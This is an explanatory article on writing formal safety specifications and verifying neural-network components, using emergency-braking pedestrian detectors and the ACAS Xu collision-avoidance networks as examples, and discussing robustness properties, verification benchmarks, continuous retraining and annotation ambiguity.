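# Safety specifications for machine-learned components that keep learning after deployment

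## What is a safety specification, and what does it mean for a component to keep learning?

A safety specification states precisely what a machine, or one part of it, must do and under which conditions, so that someone can check a design against it. Engineers routinely write them for computer chips and device drivers. They struggle to write them for parts that learn their behaviour from training data, especially when those parts keep changing after customers have bought the product.

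In a car with camera-based automatic emergency braking, the camera sends an image many times a second to a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The component outputs the position of every pedestrian it detects. A conventional control program compares those positions with the car's speed and path, and applies the brakes when a collision is close. Before the manufacturer can prove that this system is safe, someone must write down how the car behaves, what can happen around it, and which outcomes count as unsafe.

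### The three inputs to a proof

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof, mostly by computer search, to show that a design meets its specification. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the task as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property φ. A program called a verifier takes all three and outputs yes or no. Yes means that S satisfies φ in every situation that E allows. With a no, the verifier usually supplies a counterexample, a run of the system that ends in a violation. Logicians write the yes case as

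S ∥ E ⊨ φ

which reads "S, running together with E, satisfies φ". For the braking car, S takes in the learned component, the control program, the brakes and the mechanics of the vehicle. E holds the pedestrians, the other traffic, the road surface and the light.

φ can be short. Seshia and colleagues use the requirement that a moving car keep a minimum distance from every object. Applied to pedestrians, with one metre as the minimum, this becomes a formula of temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time:

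□ (v > 0 → d ≥ 1 m)

Here v is the car's speed and d is its distance to the nearest pedestrian. The box means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if … then". The formula therefore means that at every moment, if the car is moving, the nearest pedestrian is at least one metre away.

Without φ, there is nothing to check. A computer can generate any number of journeys from S and E alone, but none of them is a failure until somebody has defined failure. A test score also needs such a definition. A detector that finds 99% of the pedestrians in a set of photographs passes or fails only once somebody has set the required percentage and specified which photographs it applies to.

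The environment model E needs as much care as φ. Suppose E allows a pedestrian to step out from behind a van five metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. On a dry road, braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 12 metres to stop, so the verifier will report a violation of φ however good the camera is. E can also include things that never happen, such as pedestrians who appear out of thin air. Such extra behaviour is usually acceptable when verifying device drivers, Seshia and colleagues note, but for city traffic it would probably produce so many spurious bug reports that the verification would be useless.

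### Safety properties and contracts

The formula for the braking car is a safety property, which requires that some stated bad event never happens. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the traditional short form, "something bad never happens", and also lists liveness, "something good will eventually happen". A few seconds of recording can show that a car broke a safety property, but no recording, however long, can show that it broke a liveness property, because the good event might still happen later.

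No camera system is perfect, so engineers often need a weaker safety property that allows the bad event with at most a stated probability per hour of driving. One collision then no longer proves that the system violates the property, and E must include how often each situation arises as well as which situations can arise.

Safety properties also have trivial solutions. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies the formula, and so does a car whose detector reports a pedestrian dead ahead in every image, because the brakes never release. A usable specification therefore needs a second requirement that limits needless braking. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) sets out twelve criteria that the robotaxi company Waymo applies before it approves a release, including one for predicted collisions and another for impeded progress, meaning improper stops,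 strandings and slowings.

The pedestrian behind the van shows why a property alone is rarely enough. Engineers usually write a contract, a specification that states what the system or component may assume about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. Farrell and colleagues call this assumption/guarantee style a fundamental pattern that many specifications follow. For the whole car, a contract might assume a dry road, a speed of at most 50 km/h and no pedestrian entering the car's path less than 20 metres ahead, and might guarantee the one-metre formula. For the camera component alone, it might assume daylight, a clean lens and a pedestrian at least half visible between 5 and 40 metres away, and guarantee a reported position within 0.2 seconds, accurate to half a metre. These figures are invented but consistent. The car covers about 3 metres in 0.2 seconds, and adding the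 12 metres of braking, the half-metre error and the one-metre margin gives less than 17 metres, which is within the assumed 20.

When snow covers the lens, the contract's assumption fails, so the contract no longer guarantees anything. The component has not broken the contract, but this does not make the pedestrian any safer. Operating conditions make up a large part of a contract's assumptions. They are the stated range of places, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which the system is meant to work.

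The component's contract is still incomplete because it does not define "pedestrian" in terms of the component's input. Instruments can measure speed and distance, but the component receives a grid of pixel values, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the grids that show a pedestrian. If the manufacturer had such a formula, it could install that instead of training the component.

### Frozen models and models that change

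A learned component gets its behaviour from training. Engineers choose a model structure, which is in effect a very large formula with blanks for numbers called parameters. A training program runs the formula on example images that people have already labelled with the right answers, measures the errors, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce them. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) points out that engineers cannot set these values by hand, so they also lack the usual design document, written before the component exists. Even modest models can have millions of parameters. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested two learned planners, components that choose a car's path, with about two million and six million parameters.

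A frozen model has parameters that do not change between approved releases. Freezing makes S a definite object, so a proof about S remains true until the next release. S may still be too large to analyse well.

Continuous learning, in the broad sense, is any change to a deployed component's parameters based on new data. It can happen in two ways. In online learning, the running system changes its own parameters. If the braking camera learned this way, two identical cars, one sold in Tromsø and one in Seville, would have different pedestrian detectors by the end of their first winter, and nobody would have tested either detector after it changed. In periodic retraining and release, the cars only collect data. The company trains a new version elsewhere, tests it and sends it to the fleet, and every car runs a frozen model until the next release.

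Sources use the term "continuous learning" differently. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), it means a cycle of retraining and release. GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation, uses it only for incremental training during operation.

As far as their makers and regulatory sources describe them, driving systems in service are retrained and released periodically. According to Waymo, software flags poor driving in the records of its driverless fleet, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and a simulator tests the result. The company puts the new version on the road only after its safety process has confirmed the absence of unreasonable risk. Favarò and colleagues add that this approval happens "at discrete points in time" and applies to one specified configuration of hardware and software. Both accounts come from Waymo and concern robotaxis.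 GlobalAutoRegs says that regulated automotive safety systems in general, including emergency braking, do not train incrementally in the field, and that retraining produces a new version that must be validated again.

Online learning on the road remains a research proposal. *EvoPSF* (2025) proposes a method, arguing that most autonomous driving models are still trained entirely offline and can perform much worse in situations absent from their training data. Some designs fall between periodic release and online learning. In *AdaptAV* (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026), cars would upload images to a data centre, where a large, accurate model guides the retraining of the small model that fits in the car. The data centre then sends the new version back over the network. Whether this is periodic release or closer to online learning depends on how often it happens and whether anyone tests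 the new version before the car starts using it.

Periodic release is easier to control than online learning, but it does not solve the specification problem. Li and colleagues describe how a company has to work out at each update whether the new version is better than the one in service, and which situations the old version handled but the new one fails. Some of the updates in their experiments changed every parameter, and others trained a small add-on amounting to less than 2% of the total. Both kinds of update change S, so a proof about the old S does not automatically hold for the new one.

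### A decade of the same complaint

Researchers have described the missing φ in similar terms for about ten years. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, who published the first version of their paper in July 2016, named specification as one of five obstacles to verified AI. They gave the example of a module in an autonomous vehicle that tells humans from other objects, and asked, "What is the specification for such a module?" They also wrote that if a system keeps learning, verification must either allow in advance for future changes in the learner or run repeatedly as the learner changes.

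Kuwajima and colleagues, two of them engineers at the car-parts maker DENSO and the third working there and at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, gave the gap the name "lack of requirements specification". Their diagnosis starts from an ordinary habit. Developers gather all the data they can, then split it into a training part and a test part. The two parts resemble each other because they come from the same source, and how either relates to the road is unknown. A high test score then shows agreement with a sample that nobody specified. They propose writing down the make-up of the test data first, together with the performance required in each condition, and they illustrate it with these made-up figures:

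| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians classed correctly | Vehicles classed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

This does give a pass or a fail, which is more than most learned components have. But it only covers averages over a collection of images, so a detector could meet it while missing the same child in every frame. It also goes out of date. Kuwajima and colleagues note that operational data tend to drift away from the test data over time, and that the gap is hard even to detect without a stated requirement.

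A series of workshops in the United States reached much the same conclusion about autonomous systems in general. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) called the lack of actionable and unambiguous requirements "a significant bottleneck for verification".

Flinkow's *Formal Verification of Continuous-Learning Cyber-Physical Systems* describes two problems with verifying cyber-physical systems, which are machines under software control, such as cars and aircraft. Specifications for single components are "frequently unavailable or entirely nonexistent", so most tools check a few generic properties of the neural network by itself. Most approaches also assume that the model stops learning once it is deployed. This second problem matters less for the cars now in service. Under periodic release, every version is frozen while in use, so the assumption holds and a company can rerun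 a verifier on each version, though this takes resources. The assumption fails outright only for online learning. Missing specifications are a problem in both cases, because a verifier needs a specification to check the model against.

The complaint is still current. In June 2026, Farrell and colleagues published a report on a June 2024 workshop of 30 specialists in verification, robotics and software agents. They list "even defining properties of interest" among the open problems of systems that learn, and one of their two examples is avoiding collisions with pedestrians. They ask for new languages for stating what it means for a perception component to be correct, and their roadmap puts specification languages for component contracts 10 to 20 years away.

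The same report describes a robot arm for removing debris from orbit. A team wrote and formalised 20 requirements for it, covering matters such as collision avoidance, the point of contact and the force applied. The team proved properties of the design and used monitoring programs to check requirements while the system ran. Machine learning is not central to that robot, and its requirements mostly concern positions and forces, which engineers already know how to specify.

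## Which properties of neural networks have been formally specified so far?

Researchers have written formal properties for learned components too, mostly for neural networks. A neural network takes a list of numbers, passes it through layers of simple arithmetic units called nodes, and outputs another list. For the braking camera, the input would be the pixel values and the output would be the reported positions with confidence scores.

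Verifiers for neural networks typically handle properties of one form:

for every input x: if x ∈ X, then f(x) ∈ Y

Here f is the function that the network computes, X is a set of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. The specification is a contract in which X is the assumption and Y is the guarantee, and a counterexample is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. Y is often easy to write down, for instance "the score for 'pedestrian' is the highest". X is harder because whoever writes the specification has to define it in terms of the numbers that enter the network.

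*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) sorts existing properties into three families. Geometric properties mostly cover small regions around known data points. Hyper-properties must hold for every input, and checking them usually means comparing two runs of a network. Domain-specific properties depend on what the input numbers represent, such as a distance or a speed.

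### Robustness around a single input

The best-known geometric property is local robustness: small changes to one given input do not change the output class. For an input x̂ and a limit ε on the change to each of its numbers, the formula is

for every x: if |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then class(x) = class(x̂)

A hypothetical detector takes the brightness of two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and reports a pedestrian whenever m = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3 is positive. For the photograph x̂ = (0.6, 0.4), m is 0.5, so the detector reports a pedestrian. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the most harmful change darkens the first by ε and brightens the second by ε, which lowers m by 3ε. With ε = 0.1, m never falls below 0.2, so the detector is robust at this photograph. With ε = 0.2, the image can become (0.4, 0.6), where m is −0.1 and the detector no longer reports a pedestrian.

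This calculation is hard for larger networks because they are not linear. Many consist of ReLU nodes, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Once we fix which nodes pass numbers on, the rest is linear and about as simple as the two-pixel case, but 300 nodes allow up to 2³⁰⁰ such patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a search method that rules out most patterns without checking them one by one. They tried it on five arbitrary inputs of an aircraft network. At one input, it found a counterexample for ε = 0.05 and proved that none exists for ε = 0.025. At another, it took about four hours to prove robustness for ε = 0.1. They concluded that acceptable thresholds would have to be set separately for each input.

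Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) write in *The CAISAR Platform* that local robustness dominates the field. They explain that for inputs such as images or text, it is often impractical or impossible to specify what the network should compute, but robustness is still well defined. To specify robustness for the braking camera, an engineer needs a photograph, its label and a value for ε, but not a definition of "pedestrian".

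The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives a rough measure of this dominance. Its organisers run every tool on the same instances, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit, and grouped into sets called benchmarks. The main track had 16 benchmarks in the 2025 round (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 round had 24 (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Going by the descriptions in the 2026 paper, 11 of the 24 test robustness around data points, and they hold 2,227 of the 3,373 instances, or 66%. One sentence-classification benchmark supplies 1,080 of these, and without it the share is half.

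Building a good verifier now seems easier than finding a property worth verifying. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108, and two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. These scores somewhat overstate how capable the tools are, since a benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it.

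Robustness is a weak property for a safety argument because a robust detector can still be wrong. A detector that reports a pedestrian in every image is perfectly robust. One that misses a child in a photograph can be robust there too, in which case it misses the child in every neighbouring image. The neighbourhoods are also small, and a pedestrian who takes one step moves the image far outside them. One 2026 benchmark for image classifiers uses ε = 1/255, which is one level on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Another moves the camera by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, instead of changing pixels independently.

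Even this modest property is hard to guarantee. Ladner and colleagues list classifiers that one participant trained to be provably robust. On a standard set of small photographs, with ε = 2/255, one of them classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 66.0% as both correct and robust. For a comparable network with ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

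The benchmark closest to the braking camera uses a cut-down version of the object detector YOLOv2 on 52-by-52-pixel images. Its property holds if, under every allowed change to the image, at least one predicted box still shows the same object with enough confidence. This is useful for checking a detector, but it does not bound the error in the estimated distance to the pedestrian, which the brakes depend on.

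Ideally, X would contain exactly the images the camera will capture in service. Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases this set has no precise mathematical definition, so researchers usually approximate it with small regions around the training images. Local robustness therefore serves as a substitute for both the environment model and the requirement.

### Properties that compare several runs

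Global robustness drops the reference photograph and covers all pairs of similar inputs:

for every x₁ and x₂: if |x₁ − x₂| ≤ ε, then |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ δ

Katz and colleagues check global robustness by encoding two copies of the network, each with its own input. This doubles the number of ReLU nodes and removes the restriction to a small input region, and they completed such proofs only for small networks.

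For output classes, only a network that gives the same answer everywhere can satisfy the strict version. If an image of a pedestrian gradually changes into an image of an empty road, the class has to switch somewhere, and the images just before and after the switch are nearly identical. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a newer variant, confidence-based robustness, which allows such switches only near the boundary between classes.

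Monotonicity compares two inputs that have a natural order. In Seshia, Desai and colleagues' *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, the example is a network that decides on loans: if applicant A earns more than applicant B and everything else is equal, then A should get the loan if B does. The formula is

for every x₁ and x₂: if x₁ ⪯ x₂, then f(x₁) ⪯ f(x₂)

where ⪯ stands for the order on inputs on the left and the order on outputs on the right. Fairness properties often have a similar structure. Individual fairness requires similar outputs for similar people, and counterfactual fairness requires the same decision for a person in a hypothetical world where a protected attribute, such as sex, is different. Demographic parity does not fit the pattern, because it constrains probabilities across a whole population: the chance of each outcome must not depend on the protected attribute.

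These properties are easiest to write when each input number has its own meaning, such as income. Individual pixels have no such meaning, but Seshia, Desai and colleagues describe a version for images, semantic invariance, under which a car detector should give the same answer when the car in the image moves or changes size. Writing that as a formula requires a way to generate all the shifted and resized images, and the property then covers only the images the generator can produce.

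In theory, a property that compares runs need not belong to a harder complexity class. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that monotonicity and counterfactual fairness are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, like ordinary properties with intervals for X and Y. Roughly, this means that a counterexample is quick to check once found, but no known method decides every case quickly.

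All these formulas vary the inputs and hold the parameters fixed. Wurm also studies what happens when each parameter may take any value in a narrow interval. Verification then becomes a harder kind of problem, even for networks without ReLU nodes, which are otherwise easy to verify. Unknown parameters multiply unknown node values, so the verifier must solve polynomial equations instead of linear ones. Wurm is concerned with memory faults and attacks, but a proof covering every version that a learning component could reach within those intervals would have the same form.

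### What the standard language can express

Most verifiers read properties in a shared language called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file gives the conditions that a counterexample to the property must meet. For local robustness, the conditions are that each input value lies between a lower and an upper bound, and that some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If the verifier shows that no input meets all these conditions, the property holds.

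Version 1.0 can express bounds and linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs of a single network. It is verbose. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the one-line robustness formula grows to a couple of thousand lines for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes. It also cannot refer to two networks, two runs of the same network, or nodes inside a network.

Users have worked around these limits by changing the network. One VNN-COMP benchmark, on steering an aircraft along a taxiway, needed a condition that linked outputs to inputs, so its proposers added a connection that copies the inputs into the output. A benchmark on electricity grids needed sines and cosines, which the language lacks, so its proposers built that part of the specification into the network. Others merge several networks into one. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that these users are verifying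 a different file from the ones they deploy.

Their new version allows several networks in one query, several inputs and outputs for each, and conditions on internal nodes. A query can declare two networks "equal", which makes it possible to express global robustness and monotonicity without merging them. It can also declare them "isomorphic", meaning they have the same structure but different parameters. Roy and colleagues suggest using this to compare a network before and after retraining. For example, a company could ask whether the old and new pedestrian detectors agree on every image within ε of a given photograph.

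Version 2.0 also adds the formal grammar and exact mathematical meaning that version 1.0 lacked, and it requires users to declare which type of number they mean. Many verifiers calculate with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every step, so a proof may not hold for the deployed network. Users who accept that risk must now say so by choosing the type "real".

Answering a query in version 2.0 still means determining whether some assignment of inputs satisfies all the stated conditions. The language has no notation for probabilities or for runs of unlimited length, so it cannot express a limit on missed pedestrians per hour of driving, or the formula □ (v > 0 → d ≥ 1 m) for the whole car. The new features have had little use in the competition so far. Every main-track benchmark in 2026 came in both versions, and only four smaller benchmarks, with 200 instances in all, existed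 in version 2.0 alone. Two of those, judging by their names, concern monotonicity and isomorphic pairs in the ACAS Xu aircraft networks.

### ACAS Xu, where the inputs have meanings

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its designers modeled an encounter mathematically as a partially observable Markov decision process, which describes how a situation develops when sensors give incomplete information and each action carries a penalty. From this model they computed a table of the best advice for each situation, aiming to prevent collisions with as few unnecessary alerts as possible. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

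There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU nodes and takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
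- the intruder's speed

The network scores each of five advisories, and the one with the lowest score is selected. The advisories are clear of conflict (no turn), weak left and weak right at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right at 3 degrees per second.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of these networks. Property 3 states that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". In the general form, X is a box of intervals for the five inputs. "Directly ahead" puts θ close to 0, and an intruder flying head-on has ψ close to π, or 180 degrees. Y is the condition

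score(clear of conflict) > min(score(weak left), score(weak right), score(strong left), score(strong right))

The verifier looked for an input in the box that breaks this condition. It found none in any of the 42 networks to which the property applied. The search took 28,156 seconds in total, nearly eight hours, and divided the problem into cases 52,080 times. The other results were more mixed, as this selection shows:

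| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" below a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| Similar to the above | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
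| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by the 1 network tested |

In the last row, the counterexample was an input for which the network's output differed from the table's, and Katz and colleagues announced that retraining would correct it. The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable, and the error was in the property. It had not allowed for the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

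Such judgements were possible because the networks copy something people already understood. Cordeiro and colleagues say that the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software formulated the properties. Those engineers had inputs with physical meanings, a model that defined good advice, and a table to consult when a network's output looked odd. A pedestrian detector has no such table to check against, only labelled examples, for reasons the next section explains.

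Several other competition benchmarks with meaningful properties involve measured quantities. In one, a network predicts the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings, and some of the benchmark's properties require the prediction to fall in an expected range when the readings fall in theirs. The electricity grid benchmark limits how far a network's proposed settings may violate physical constraints, such as the maximum flow on a transmission line.

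### Whole flights instead of single advisories

All ten ACAS Xu properties are open-loop, meaning each concerns one run of one network. Preventing collisions, the system's purpose, is a closed-loop property because it depends on both the networks and the aircraft they steer, over many successive advisories.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that closed-loop property. To make the task as easy as they reasonably could, they assumed that sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A safe system should at least satisfy the property under these conditions.

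Their method works backwards from a collision. They define a near mid-air collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation, and divide all such situations into 1,267,200 cells by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and type of vertical motion. For each cell, a program computes every situation one second earlier from which the aircraft could have arrived. It rounds these situations to a grid, runs the networks on the grid points, and keeps only the situations in which a network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. The program then repeats this step, going back one more second each time. If it runs out of earlier situations, no route leads to that cell. If it reaches a situation where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, it has found a complete route from a normal start to a collision.

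Rounding makes the search finite but slightly changes the system, so Bak and Tran replayed each route on the original networks without rounding. If the replay was safe, they refined the grid and tried again.

The attempted proof failed, usually in less than a minute, and revealed collisions that also occurred in the original system. In one, a slow aircraft received a turn advisory as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but the turn came too late. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as θ jumped from −π to π. These values describe the same direction but are far apart as network inputs.

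Bak and Tran did prove a narrower contract, that the rounded version of the system is safe when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and required checking 3.7 million cases. The rounded version is unsafe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second. Random testing would probably have missed this collision. For encounters in which the vertical separation was shrinking, as it was here, they ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulations and found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch. In such encounters, none of the simulated collisions occurred with the aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

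So property 3 can hold for all 42 networks while the system that contains them still flies into an intruder. The property rules out one bad advisory in one kind of situation, and no list of such properties establishes safe flight without an analysis of how the aircraft moves between advisories. The collision with the slow aircraft is an especially clear example, because the network advised a turn at the first opportunity.

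Bak and Tran tested an early prototype. They ran the networks but not the original table, so it is unclear whether the compression caused the collisions or the table would have led to them too. Some of the encounters also involve extreme combinations of speed that may be rare in practice.

Sheikhi and Bak (2023) later proposed a series of closed-loop ACAS Xu benchmarks that builds up from small uncertainties to the full problem. The 2026 competition still used the ten open-loop properties for its main ACAS Xu benchmark, but it also included two other benchmarks, with 92 instances in total, that build the motion of the controlled system into the network under test so that a property can cover the closed loop. The systems in both benchmarks have at most six state variables.

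## Why is it hard to say what a perception component should do?

The engineers behind ACAS Xu could write "the intruder is directly ahead" as an interval because one of the network's five inputs is an angle. A camera component has no input that stands for a person. "Detect every pedestrian" sounds just as plain, and in the usual form for network properties it becomes

for every image x: if x ∈ P, then the detector reports a pedestrian in x

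where P is the set of images that show a pedestrian. As in most such properties, the input set is the hard part.

### From a sentence to a set of pixel grids

With 256 brightness levels, there are so many possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels that their number has more than 24,000 digits. Nobody can list the ones that show a pedestrian, so the perception component needs a rule for identifying them.

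A rule about pixel values cannot specify when a perception component should detect a child. Images of the same child in a white coat at noon and in a dark coat at dusk have almost no pixel values in common, yet removing the child from the dusk image would leave almost all of its pixels unchanged.

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out that defining a pedestrian by body parts explains one unspecifiable concept using four others. They write such a definition in formal logic: an object is a pedestrian if it has two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, all connected. A program can check this formula against a grid of pixels only if someone has defined terms such as "leg" and "torso" in terms of pixels. They call this the grounding problem.

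A third rule is based on the street instead of the image, and puts x in P if a person was in view when the camera took it. The braking system depends on this fact, and the rule gives a definite answer for nearly every image. But a person and a life-size cardboard figure of that person can produce the same pixels, so no function of a single image can classify both correctly. The specification would have to allow some rate of error or cover only images in which the difference is visible, and "visible" has no definition over pixels either.

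Some cases are unclear under any rule. A reflection in a shop window shows a pedestrian where nobody is standing, although a real one is probably nearby. Someone in a bear costume is a pedestrian but may not look like one. A child behind a parked car may show only a hand. The camera contract sketched earlier assumed that at least half of the pedestrian is visible, but checking that assumption requires knowing how much of the child is behind the car.

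*Toward Requirements Specification for Machine-Learned Components* (Rahimi, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses "pedestrian" as its example of a hard-to-specify concept. The position paper, written for requirements engineers (who specify what software must do), proposes extracting a "universally accepted benchmark" for such concepts and comparing the dataset and the trained model with it to find gaps. This comparison could reveal that a dataset contains no wheelchair users, but it is less clear that everyone would accept the benchmark's answer on whether a person in a bear costume counts as a pedestrian.

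### How far labels settle the matter

In practice, companies have human annotators decide what counts as a pedestrian, image by image. If the annotators all applied the same concept consistently, their labels would at least define "pedestrian" by example.

Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, found that even one person's idea of a category can change over time. Nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart (set-up described in the slides *better machine learning through data*). On average, their second labels matched their first on 81.7% of the pages, which means they changed about 37 labels each. For six of the nine, the change was statistically significant on a test of symmetry, which detects pages moving into a category more often than out of it, or the reverse. Carelessness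 alone would tend to produce changes in both directions, so these six had probably changed their idea of what belonged in the category.

Web page categories are probably vaguer than "pedestrian", and most pedestrians in street photographs are easy to recognize, so the error rate in a pedestrian dataset should be much lower than 18%. But a test that requires a detector to find 99% of pedestrians means little if the annotators would change their minds about 2% of them.

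Kulesza and colleagues also built a tool that lets people group and tag doubtful items as they label, which made their labels more consistent. Consistent labels are harder to get from crowds of annotators. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) write in *Revolt* that comprehensive guidelines are often too expensive to produce, even for seemingly simple concepts. Screening out poor workers does not help, because careful workers also interpret incomplete guidelines differently.

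Two interview studies show the same problem in the car industry. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) reports seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies in the Swedish car industry (three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation firm). One interviewee, who worked on vision systems, described the typical customer requirement as "I should never miss a single pedestrian, ever", and had to break it down into something feasible. Another asked how anyone could measure whether a dataset contained "enough variety of children". A third said that hundreds of annotators had read the instructions differently, so the same type of object got one class in one image and another in the next.

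Heyn and colleagues then asked 25 practitioners at a workshop to vote on the problems. Inconsistent annotation got the most votes of any annotation problem, but only five of 31 (16%), and pixel precision got none.

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, conducted 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations. Gaps in the annotation rules for unusual cases, such as whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, came up in 16 of the interviews. A quality expert with 18 years' experience thought unambiguous annotation requirements were impossible because "images are inherently ambiguous". A data scientist saw a contradiction between keeping guidelines concise and covering every case. Annotators can differ even when told to mark only the visible parts of an object.

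Teams often revise their annotation rules after annotators find a case the rules don't cover, so one dataset can mix labels made under several versions. One interviewee could not trace which version had caused which problem. Another reported that manual checks had fallen from 10% of the annotations to 5% because of deadline pressure.

Both studies recorded the opinions of people chosen for their experience in the field. Their opinions are good evidence that practitioners struggle to define what annotators should mark. Neither study measured how often a disputed label later makes a detector miss someone.

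### Is the demand misplaced?

One could object that asking for a specification misunderstands machine learning, which exists for tasks whose rules nobody can write. On this view, the dataset is the specification, and a high score on held-out images is all the proof anyone can expect. Kuwajima and colleagues propose a disciplined version of this view, in which the test data is the requirements specification and the training data is the design specification. Human driving tests are a precedent, since examiners don't ask learners to define "pedestrian".

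The premise is sound, and Salay and Czarnecki propose adding it as a rule to ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. Under their rule, a company may use machine learning for a safety requirement only if conventional programming cannot do the job acceptably. For example, a company should program "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which is precise enough to implement with radar or laser sensors, but "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" is not precise enough to program.

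But this does not mean that a dataset can replace the specification, because a specification also applies to images that nobody has collected yet, for which the dataset has no answers. Salay and Czarnecki add that dangerous situations tend to be rare in a training set, and that agreement with the training labels proves little because the component was trained to agree with them. They also estimate that without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends no longer apply, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them.

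The comparison with the learner driver fails for a similar reason. The examiner can assume that a candidate who recognises the pedestrians on the test route will also recognise one in a bear costume, because examiner and candidate see in much the same way, but there are no grounds for assuming this about a neural network.

### Writing down part of the answer

Salay and Czarnecki's alternative is a partial specification: a constraint that every input and output of the component must satisfy, with no claim to describe all correct behaviour. For a detector that answers yes or no, they distinguish two forms:

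- sufficient condition: if C(x) holds, the detector must answer yes
- necessary condition: if the detector answers yes, C(x) must hold

One proposed sufficient condition for being a pedestrian is having arms, legs, a torso and a head in a standing posture. A proposed necessary condition is a height below 8 feet (about 2.4 metres). The specification can also include invariants, such as that moving everything one pixel to the right must not change the answer. Context adds other constraints. For example, a figure inside a shop window cannot be classed as a pedestrian, because it may be a mannequin. Engineers can use these constraints to choose training data, penalise violations during training, verify the finished model and monitor it on the road.

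The conditions on shape and height are not strictly true. A mannequin has arms and legs, and a man with a child on his shoulders can form a single object taller than 8 feet. Salay and Czarnecki allow for this by saying the conditions hold with high likelihood, but a verifier that looks for a single counterexample cannot use such conditions as they stand.

A bigger weakness is that the easiest constraints to check mostly limit needless braking. A necessary condition catches only false alarms, so a detector that never reports anybody satisfies all such conditions. A detector can also satisfy an invariant, like local robustness, while missing the child in every version of the image. Only a sufficient condition rules out missing her, and the grounding problem makes that the hardest kind of condition to write.

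Salay and Czarnecki offer two ways around this problem. One is to describe the human body as a jointed wire-frame figure, which people can understand and a program can fit to pixels. Such models have worked for pedestrian detection, but they learn partly from examples, so the data still defines part of the concept. The other is to require more than necessary. A car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian, and it need not tell pedestrians from other obstacles unless it must choose which of two obstacles to hit. This is attractive for emergency braking, but the car still needs to recognise people, because a car that brakes for every drifting plastic bag brakes too often, and a person on the kerb is not yet an obstacle.

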